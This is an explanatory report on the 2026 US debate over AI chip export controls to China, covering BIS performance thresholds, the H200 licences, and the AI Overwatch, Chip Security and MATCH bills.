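# Washington's debate over AI export controls during Xi Jinping's September 2026 visit

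## What could American companies sell to China when Xi arrived?

Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, while American politicians were debating which artificial intelligence (AI) chips and chipmaking machines China may buy. Three bills to tighten the rules were pending in Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily ban sales of the most powerful chips, the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported chips, and the MATCH Act would press allied countries to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. President Donald Trump had loosened some controls, and Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), two American designers of AI chips, could now seek licences to sell products that China could not buy a year earlier. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), Senate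 Democrats used the first day of the visit to demand votes on export-control bills that Republicans had agreed to attach to the annual defense policy bill. That bill would not move until after the November elections.

When Xi arrived, what American companies could sell to China depended mostly on a chip's measured computing power and on how officials treated applications to sell chips that exceeded the limit.

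### How a chip gets a licence

Export controls are government rules that ban companies from sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or require them to get a licence first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

An exporter starts by classifying the product under BIS's Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code, a technical description and a table of destinations. AI chips belong to entry 3A090. Paragraph a covers the stronger chips, which need a licence for any destination. Paragraph b covers weaker chips, which need one only for certain groups of countries, including China. A third paragraph covers fast memory sold separately from processors. A chip too weak for paragraph a or b needs no licence on performance grounds, but the exporter must still check the buyer, because BIS also restricts sales to listed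 companies and military users.

When a chip needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS with a purchase order and the total computing power on offer. BIS will generally license no more units than the order specifies, according to a late August 2026 copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints US trade rules. BIS and other agencies review the application under one of two standards. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each sale on its own facts and may still refuse it.

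Most of the change under Trump came at this second stage, in what happens to an application once a chip exceeds the performance thresholds. The administration kept the thresholds themselves, which date from October 2023, when BIS rewrote entry 3A090 in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

It could do so quickly because Congress, which has the constitutional power to regulate foreign commerce, has handed much of its authority over exports to the executive branch, most recently through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets BIS put a new rule into force immediately, without prior notice or public comment. Congress can take a decision back only by passing a statute, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes a precedent from the defense authorization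 act for fiscal year 1999, in which lawmakers worried about technology transfer to China reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles and moved control over them from Commerce to the State Department.

### How BIS measures a chip

The number that matters is total processing performance, or TPP. The definition and the thresholds stand in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints the whole entry:

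TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

To run an AI model, a chip mostly repeats one small step, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate for these steps, in trillions per second. Datasheets count each step as two operations, which is where the 2 comes from, so 2 × MacTOPS is the advertised speed in teraflops (TFLOPS, trillions of operations per second). The bit length is the size of the numbers. Chips tend to run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels most of that difference. If the results still differ, the exporter must use the highest one. Exporters add up the performance of all the processing units on the chip, and they ignore the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

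For most purposes, then, TPP is the 16-bit speed in TFLOPS times 16.

A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the processor die in square millimetres. Without it a designer could sell several small, efficient chips in place of one big one. The two measures together give the thresholds:

- Paragraph a (the stronger chips): a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
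- Paragraph b (the weaker band): a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Neither paragraph covers chips for uses other than data centres, such as gaming computers, if their TPP is below 4,800. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) amended the entry in April, but only to move a deadline, and left the thresholds unchanged.

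Three Nvidia chips show how these thresholds apply. The first, the H20, is a cut-down product that Nvidia designed for China. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) lists its speed as 148 TFLOPS. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400, which corresponds to 150 TFLOPS. The lower threshold of 1,600 would still catch the H20 if its density were at least 3.2, which at that TPP means a die of 740 square millimetres or less. The actual die measures about 814, so the density is 2.9 and the lower threshold doesn't catch it either.

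The H200 is from the same generation, Hopper, but doesn't have the cuts. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* puts a liquid-cooled version of Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, at 2,500 TFLOPS, 153 per cent more than the H200. That implies about 988 TFLOPS for the H200. The B200, a standard Blackwell chip, reaches 2,250. The last column below uses the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS introduced in January 2026 for chips it would consider licensing.

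| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | TPP | Compared with 4,800 | Compared with 21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | about half | far below |
| H200 | about 988 | about 15,800 | 3.3 times | three-quarters |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 times | 1.7 times |

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued against the sales. Its paper *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* rates the H200 at almost six times the H20, while the TPP figures give 6.7. It also puts the H200 at almost ten times the export threshold, which is true only of the 1,600 threshold for dense chips.

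### From the H20 ban to the H200 licences

In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20. The chip was below every threshold on the list, so the government told Nvidia that this particular product now needed a licence. Three months later the administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

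On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. A legal analysis on JD Supra sets out the terms. The decision raised the TPP of the chips Nvidia could sell to China from just under the 2,400 threshold to more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia still could not sell China its Blackwell chips, including the B30A, which Trump had already refused China in trade negotiations, according to the Institute for Progress.

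The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a regulation on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a bandwidth of 4,800. The MI325X, which BIS names alongside it, has a higher TPP but also qualifies. The B200's TPP is enough to disqualify it. BIS also limited the policy to products already on sale in the United States on the day of publication, which excludes new chips designed to fall just under the limits.

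The easier standard comes with conditions, and an exporter who will not certify them falls back under the presumption of denial.

For each product, the computing power a company exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States since launch. The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Because the total is cumulative, the limit is generous for a chip that came out in late 2024. Khawam estimates that it allows nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, roughly twice the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026.

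Next, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications before any shipment leaves the country. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no stake in any party to the sale. It may test a sample from each batch. Testing establishes that a shipment contains H200s and nothing more powerful, but it has no bearing on who uses the chips afterwards.

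BIS relies on declarations from the exporter, which must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons users and describe how the buyer screens its own customers. The exporter must also list any users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places who will rent the chips over the internet. A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. Khawam reports that Janet Egan and James Sanders, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, saw "significant verification challenges" because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. BIS reserved the right to check the certifications by any method it chooses, but the regulation does not set up inspections in Chinese data centres.

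The relaxation also covers only exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, as does a dealer who wants to re-export them to China from a third country.

The administration collects the government's 25 per cent through a tariff, and the figure does not appear in the BIS rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the tariff as a parallel increase in duties on semiconductors with the same performance thresholds. The testing condition helps make this possible, because the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan must enter the United States for laboratory testing before they go on to China, and the duty is due on entry. The administration probably chose this method because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but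 critics have still questioned the tariff's legality.

The number of licences that followed was largely secret until after the summit. In September 2026 the public had little more than Nvidia's account, repeated by Roll Call, that H200 licences had come in May and had not generated much interest. On 19 November, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), so licensing had begun before May. Tencent's share was 150,000 chips, Alibaba's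 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's 4,000.

All four of those companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. That did not disqualify them, apparently because the January conditions use BIS's own definition of a military end user, not the Pentagon's list. The total of 879,000 is close to Khawam's estimate of what the volume limit would allow, but this may be a coincidence, since the records mix Nvidia's chips with AMD's. An approval only permits a company to export the chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Few H200s had reached China by the summer.

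### What the Busan truce suspended

Trump and Xi struck a separate bargain over companies and minerals when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. As part of a trade truce that also included concessions on tariffs and farm goods, each government suspended for a year an export control it had announced that autumn.

The American side suspended the Affiliates Rule, which BIS had issued in September 2025, for a year. Before the rule, restrictions on a blacklisted company applied only to the company named, and a subsidiary under another name could often keep buying. The rule extended the restrictions to any business at least 50 per cent owned by listed firms, and the suspension reopened the gap. Nextgov's *Dem senators take umbrage with new China tech trade* (2025) reported that ten Democratic senators, including Ron Wyden and the minority leader, Chuck Schumer, wrote to Trump on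 12 November asking him to restore the controls. They argued that the pause would give blacklisted firms a year to rearrange their ownership, so the rule might cover far fewer businesses if it ever returned.

China suspended the rare earth controls that its commerce ministry had announced on 9 October 2025. Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking machines, and China refines most of the world's supply. The October measures added five metals to the seven that China had controlled since April. They would also have required foreign manufacturers to get a Chinese licence to export certain goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. The April controls on the first seven stayed in place.

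The truce did not change the thresholds in entry 3A090, and Trump's H200 decision came more than five weeks after it. On the first day of Xi's visit, Schumer charged that Trump had "negotiated away our export controls". That description fits the Affiliates Rule well but the H200 less well, because the administration changed its own policy on the H200 and took a share of the sales. Both suspensions were due to lapse in November 2026, about seven weeks after Xi's arrival, unless the two governments extended them.

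The table shows what American companies could sell to China on 23 September 2026. It omits chipmaking machines, which fall under separate controls that Washington has worked on with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022, as American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes. In the table, "banned" means a presumption of denial. No statute forbade the sale of Blackwell chips to China, and BIS could have changed that policy as quickly as it had changed its H200 policy.

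| Status | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Banned in practice | The B200 and other data-centre chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second or more; H200s for Chinese companies' data centres abroad; H200s re-exported to China from a third country |
| Licensable, case by case | The H200, the MI325X and weaker data-centre chips above the 3A090 thresholds, for non-military users in China; the H20, under the separate licence demand of April 2025 |
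| Free of a chip licence | Data-centre chips below the 3A090 thresholds, the H20 aside; chips for other uses with a TPP below 4,800 |
| Free while the truce lasted | Goods under no other control, to unlisted subsidiaries of blacklisted companies |

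## How would the bills in Congress control and track AI chips?

The AI Overwatch Act would turn BIS's policy of refusing Blackwell sales to China into law. It would also require BIS to show Congress every proposed sale of a weaker chip, such as the H200, before approving it. The Chip Security Act deals with diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to buyers or countries that aren't allowed to have them. The Remote Access Security Act deals with Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them.

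Lawmakers rewrote the Overwatch and chip-security bills several times between May 2025 and July 2026. Some edits that look small change the bills substantially.

### Which chips the Overwatch Act would ban

Brian Mast introduced the bill on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump announced the H200 sales. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compared his plan to congressional review of arms sales and reported that it would apply to any processor at least as capable as the H20. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, followed on 30 April with the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). In late June, Mast proposed adding nearly the same text to the House defense bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

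Both texts apply only to data-centre chips. BIS could still license a "covered" chip for China after notifying Congress, but it would have to deny all licences for the most powerful ones, which the bill calls "restricted".

The definition of a covered chip repeats the processing thresholds of entry 3A090 and adds a test of how fast the chip exchanges data. A chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second is covered even if it falls short of the processing thresholds. The H20 falls just short of them, but its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the new limit. On these figures, the memory test covers the H20, as Khawam thought it might.

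A covered chip becomes restricted if it meets any of these tests:

- **A TPP of 21,000 or more.** This is BIS's own ceiling from January, which already rules out the B200.
- **A TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 21 or more.** The H200 escapes narrowly, since 15,800 divided by a die of 814 square millimetres gives 19.4. Half a B200 would not. Its TPP of 18,000 is under the ceiling, but on a die of about the same size its density would be about 22.
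- **A first sale after 1 January 2026, for any chip that meets the ordinary processing thresholds.** The January rule already denies such chips the easier review, and the bill would make refusal mandatory.

The ban would depend on the buyer as well as the chip's destination. It would cover any company that is based or headquartered in a "country of concern", or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. Those countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the secretary of state could add others that are under an American arms embargo. The president could not waive the ban, even in an emergency.

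The April and June texts set no end date, but they freeze the thresholds until 24 months after the Commerce Department sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China. BIS could then raise the thresholds and let stronger chips through if an interagency committee agreed by majority vote, BIS consulted Congress 30 days ahead and the change did not harm national security. *Tech* (2026), a news item Banks posted on his website, put the ban at two years, probably meaning this freeze. It reported that senators had cut the period to 18 months in the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes that the senator in charge of a bill adds all at once. Banks gave the same figure in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

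The six-month difference matters because Trump leaves office in January 2029. If the ban began with enactment in December 2026, a two-year ban would cover almost all of his remaining term, while an 18-month ban would end in June 2028 and leave him about seven months to license Blackwell sales.

Until then the ban would change little in practice, because BIS already rejects such applications. Supporters such as the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) promote the bill as codifying Trump's own prohibition. But the bill would stop BIS from reversing the policy by itself, as it did with the H200.

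Khawam has doubts about writing a ban into law, because laws tend to outlive the reasons for them. He sees a strong case for also reviewing the most powerful chips sale by sale. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom he quotes, would ban all AI chip exports to China. The disagreement is partly about the administration, since review works if officials drop a sale when Congress objects. Khawam concedes that the bill's drafters probably could not count on that.

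### Thirty days to stop a sale

For a covered chip such as the H200, BIS would send the application and the proposed licence to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. These documents would list the buyer, the number of chips and the licence conditions. BIS would then wait 30 days before approving the sale, or 60 if it sent the documents between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer recess.

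The Commerce Department would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to American buyers, erode the American lead in installed computing power or harm national security. It would have to certify that there are enforceable means of ensuring that the buyer does not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations, even indirectly, and that the government has "no information" that the buyer does. The department would have to supply the analysis behind these certifications.

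That last certification could be a bigger obstacle than a vote in Congress. For example, an official who certified that the government had no such information about Tencent would contradict the Pentagon's published list of alleged military-backed companies. But Commerce would sign its own certifications, and neither text gives anyone the power to overrule a doubtful one.

Mast's version lets Congress block a licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. A joint resolution becomes law the same way a bill does, so the president can veto it. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes the votes of 290 representatives and 67 senators.

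The timing also favours the president. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a resolution. If Congress passed its resolution on day 20, the president could wait until day 31 to veto it, by which time BIS could have issued the licence. Both houses would have to pass the resolution by about day 17 to leave even one day for override votes. The law on arms sales lets senators force a vote on such a resolution through a fast-track procedure, but Mast's bill has no similar provision.

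Congress's reviews of arms sales give a fair idea of what to expect. Since 1976 the executive branch has had to notify Congress of major sales, usually 30 days ahead. Khawam reports that members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval and that none has stopped a sale. Members exert their influence earlier, during a confidential stage of 20 to 40 days, when a senior committee member can place a "hold" on a sale and the State Department usually waits. Holds are a custom with no legal force, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one to proceed with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Khawam doubts the same custom would develop for chip sales, because the bill is meant to constrain an administration that opposes its purpose.

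A determined president would probably win nearly every dispute over a single licence, but Congress would mainly gain information. Had these rules applied, it would have received every application behind the 879,000 approved chips at least a month before approval. A resolution could name the buyer and the quantity, so a contested sale would be public before the chips shipped.

The April Senate text has the 30-day wait but no clause on joint resolutions, though Congress can pass a law against a sale without such a clause. Banks' July summary of the version in the defense bill lists the 18-month ban, a prohibition on blanket approvals, and certifications about American supply, factory capacity, end users and remote access. It doesn't mention a power to block individual sales.

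The April and June texts would also end every earlier licence to sell covered chips to countries of concern on the day the bill became law, cancelling whatever part of the 879,000 had not shipped. BIS would then have to refuse each new application within one business day, until 14 days after the Commerce Department delivered its strategy. Neither text sets a deadline for the strategy, so an administration that wanted to resume sales could write it quickly. But it would have to address whether China would really cut back its own chip production if it could buy American chips, since officials who favour the sales rely on a similar assumption.

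### How signal timing locates a chip

None of this would tell BIS where a chip is a year after delivery. The Chip Security Act is an attempt to find out, and its sponsors are Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, both Republicans. Huizenga offered a version for the House defense bill in June 2026, also under the title *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that leave the United States, and several quite different things would qualify:

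- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps control of them or another body that Commerce trusts;
- "ping-based" location checks by software;
- any other method that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

A ping-based check times an echo. A trusted computer at a known location, the landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. Without the key nobody else can produce the signature, and because the number is new each time, an old answer is useless. The server records how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time puts an upper limit on the distance:

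greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in empty space. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance if the signal travels by fibre, or 150 if the checker makes no assumption about the route.

A server in Singapore might check a chip in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. The chip's answer would take 3 milliseconds over perfectly straight fibre. Cable detours, network equipment and signing the answer might stretch that to 8 milliseconds, which would put the chip within 1,200 kilometres of Singapore on the stricter assumption. The island of Hainan, in southern China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the check would rule out mainland China, although the chip could still be almost anywhere in peninsular Malaysia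 or on Sumatra.

Accuracy depends on how close the server is and how much delay the network adds. In most of Southeast Asia, the method can identify which country a chip is in, but not which building. Verification is harder near a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out China. Huizenga's text sets no standard of accuracy beyond "reliable verification".

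A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it look closer by speeding them up. A decoy computer in Malaysia that forwarded each ping to a chip in Shenzhen would reply too late. Running the chip's secret key on another machine would work if the smuggler could extract it, but disconnecting the chip from the internet is much easier. The server then gets no reply, just as it would if an honest data centre had a power cut or kept its network closed to outsiders. Unanswered pings are therefore useful only if someone is required to report them and the reports are followed up.

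### How the chip-security bill became looser

The House gradually relaxed the bill, including its reporting rules. Senator Tom Cotton's original, the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Exporters would report diversion or tampering to BIS, according to Cotton's summary. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July, extended the deadline to one year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which can cover something outside the chip, such as an inspector.

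The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42 to 0 in March 2026. By then the requirement to verify a chip's location had become a requirement to use any suitable method to check whether anyone had diverted the chip.

| Version | First requirement due | What exported chips would need | Reports to BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton's bill, May 2025 | 180 days | Location verification fitted to every covered chip | Exporters must report diversion or tampering |
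| U.S. House of Representatives draft, August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that permits location verification | Licence holders must notify BIS |
| House committee text, March 2026 | One year | Any mechanism that can reliably reveal diversion, as far as practicable | BIS's final rule must include a reporting duty |
| Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 | One year | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations go | BIS's final rule may include a reporting duty |

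The change from "must" to "may" in the last row lets BIS require a tracking system without requiring anyone to report when it fails. If BIS did require reports, they would be due whenever a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip was in a permitted place after a reasonable time for repairs, including when the chip was unplugged.

The unanimous vote in March was therefore for a milder bill than Cotton's. In September, Roll Call still described the Cotton bill, which senators had agreed to put in the manager's amendment, as requiring chips to have tracking mechanisms and exporters to provide notification. Congress would have to settle which approach to take in a final law.

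Huizenga's bill would require Commerce to report to Congress on the available mechanisms within 210 days of enactment, propose regulations within 270 days and finish them within a year. If the bill became law in late December 2026, those deadlines would fall in July, September and December 2027. The rule would cover chips already abroad by then only if someone re-exported them or transferred them to a new holder. Commerce would also study stronger mechanisms, complete a first assessment within two years of enactment, and have up to two more years to require them.

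Other provisions protect the industry. The bill does not give Commerce a mandate to require kill switches (which disable a chip from afar), geofencing (which stops a chip working outside a set area) or physical changes to hardware. Manufacturers such as TSMC that make chips to other companies' designs are exempt. Commerce could waive any requirement after giving Congress 30 days' notice. To do so, it would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules.

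### Chips rented over the internet

Chinese companies can use AI chips in other countries by renting time on servers there. Export controls mostly take effect when goods, software or technology cross a border or change hands, and renting time on a server in Malaysia involves neither. Checking the chips' location with a ping from Singapore wouldn't detect the rental, because the chips would still be where they should be.

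The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department tools to stop Chinese companies from renting overseas data centres to use Nvidia's chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Commerce would still have to decide which chips, customers and uses to restrict. Such rentals seem common enough to matter. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered capacity abroad because they feared Washington would soon cut off their remote access.

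The other bills address rentals only in some provisions. Under Banks' version of the Overwatch Act, before licensing the sale of a chip such as the H200, Commerce would have to certify that the sale would not help unauthorised parties use the chip remotely. Huizenga's text would direct Commerce to look for ways to detect whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion.

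The Overwatch Act would also make it easier for some American companies to build data centres overseas. A company that BIS designated a "trusted United States person" could send chips to most countries without a licence, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. Khawam expects the exemption to suit Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. A trusted company would have to keep at least half its computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10 per cent, screen its customers and undergo yearly audits or attestations. BIS's screening standards would determine whether it could rent computing power to Chinese customers.

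### Two orders under the old rules and the new

If a Chinese cloud company orders 10,000 H200s in September 2026 and the exporter meets the January conditions, BIS can approve the sale without telling Congress in advance.

Under the Overwatch Act, in the form Mast offered in June, the licence would lapse on the day of enactment if the chips had not shipped. Commerce would automatically refuse a new application until two weeks after the strategy reached Congress. It would then send the committees its file and wait 30 days. If the buyer were Tencent, the certification about military links would be the difficult part. If Commerce signed it, Congress would have to pass a resolution within those 30 days to block the sale, probably with two-thirds of both houses. Otherwise the sale would go ahead, some months later than under the September rules.

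The Chip Security Act would add little once those H200s were in China. The mechanisms it requires are meant to reveal illegal diversion to a "destination of concern", which includes any country under an American arms embargo. China is under one, but these chips would be there legally. The worry is that the cloud company will pass them to a military laboratory across town, and signal timing is too imprecise to detect such a short move. Only an on-site inspector could count the chips, presumably with Beijing's consent.

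Suppose a Malaysian company buys a server with eight B200s for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and BIS has no objection to the sale. Under the September rules, the company breaks the law if it resells the server to a dealer in Shenzhen, but no automatic check would alert BIS, which would have to learn of the resale from a tip, an audit or an investigation. If the company keeps the server and rents it to a Chinese AI developer, BIS generally has no export to license.

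The Overwatch Act would not restrict this sale, since neither the buyer nor its parent is Chinese, and Congress would receive no notice of it. If the buyer were the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, BIS would have to refuse a licence, though a trusted American cloud company could install the same server without one.

The Chip Security Act could help detect a server smuggled from Malaysia to Shenzhen. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a ping from Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back even at the speed of light, compared with perhaps 8 for Kuala Lumpur. A smuggler who knew this would keep the server offline, and the pings would go unanswered. Cotton's bill would require the exporter to report a diversion to BIS. Under Huizenga's bill, whether anyone had to report the unanswered pings would depend on the rule that BIS wrote. If the server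 stayed in Malaysia and a Chinese developer rented it, only the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a direct way to intervene, and BIS would first have to write a rule using that power.

### Objections to the tracking rules

Some critics think the Chip Security Act is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. A data centre that knows the date can borrow chips to fill gaps or remove incriminating equipment before the inspectors come, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the reading is sound. "Periodic" would allow BIS to require surprise visits by regulation, but also to accept scheduled audits, or attestations with no visit at all.

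Rehman also criticises the deadlines. A mechanism that Cotton wanted within 180 days might not arrive until December 2027, and a stronger one perhaps four years after enactment. These are the latest dates allowed, and Rehman urges the public to press Commerce to move sooner. In his summary, Cotton defends a longer schedule for the stronger mechanisms because chip designers plan their products years ahead. That reason hardly applies to the basic checks, which need no new hardware under the bill. Huizenga's text would have BIS consult the public at every stage, whereas BIS put its H200 policy into force without public comment.

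Rehman also asks for a compulsory register of exported chips. The bill allows Commerce to record where each chip is and who uses it, but does not require it to. Without such a list, an auditor who finds 900 chips in a building may not know that there should be 1,000.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, by contrast, thinks the bill asks for too much. In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, it argues that compulsory location checks would create new weaknesses in American chips and the systems that run on them, both in the United States and in allied countries. The danger is real in principle, because attackers can probe any software that answers outside messages. The size of the risk depends on the design. A signed random number contains none of the customer's data, and an intruder could do far less with a chip that can only report its presence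 than with one that has a remote off switch.

Huizenga's text partly addresses the objection. It leaves out kill switches and gives Commerce no mandate to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The later assessments must cover whether each method would introduce new vulnerabilities and include an estimate of what it would cost a smuggler to defeat the method on a large scale. BIS could avoid the software risk altogether by relying on audits and attestations, but it would then depend on inspectors getting access and on signers being honest.

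## How would the MATCH Act restrict chipmaking equipment?

China can also make its own AI chips, but its factories rely on machines from a few foreign companies. The most important is ASML of the Netherlands, which makes almost all of the world's advanced lithography machines. The MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware, would end most sales of these machines to China. It would also stop ASML's engineers from repairing many of the machines that Chinese chipmakers already own, which could matter more than the sales ban.

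### What the machines do

A lithography machine prints a chip's circuits with light. A laser shines through a patterned plate, and a lens projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto a silicon disc (a wafer) coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Other tools then etch the pattern into the wafer or deposit new material on it, and the factory repeats the cycle dozens of times. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the lines can be:

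finest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the printing process but can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced work use 193-nanometre light. In immersion models, a film of water under the lens raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, so a k of 0.27 gives a half-pitch of about 39 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and can print lines about a third as wide.

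Chinese factories have no EUV machines, so they use multi-patterning, which prints a fine layer in several passes, each placing its lines between those already printed. The passes must line up to within a few nanometres, and each one adds cost and another chance of error. According to FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), a briefing in support of the bill, Chinese chipmakers imported hundreds of DUV machines in 2023 and 2024. They now use these machines to make 7-nanometre-class chips, with yields (the share of chips that work) sometimes as low as 20 per cent relative to TSMC's.

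ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The Dutch government began restricting some DUV machines in 2023. A year later it extended its licence requirement to two more immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, the South China Morning Post reported. But the Dutch grant licences. ASML could still sell a version of the 1980i to China in October 2025, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*. It was still selling immersion machines there in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*.

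These machines cost around $100 million each and need frequent maintenance. If the alignment drifts, the passes no longer line up and more chips fail. Servicing and upgrades brought ASML €3.3 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, or 28 per cent of its sales, according to *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser who spoke at the FDD Action briefing, wants Congress to cut off that servicing. According to the briefing, Huawei's DUV machines could become obsolete within a few years without it. That forecast is untested, and much depends on how many spare parts Chinese firms have stored and how much their technicians have learned.

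### What allies would have to do in 150 days

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 with Republican Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. It is the third of the bills that senators agreed to put in the manager's amendment.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would first have the Commerce and State departments ask allied governments for two kinds of control, starting on the day of enactment. Under one, allies would require a licence to sell or service particular machines anywhere in China and would have a policy of refusing it. Factories that foreign companies already own and run there would be exempt, so a South Korean firm could keep equipping its existing Chinese plant.

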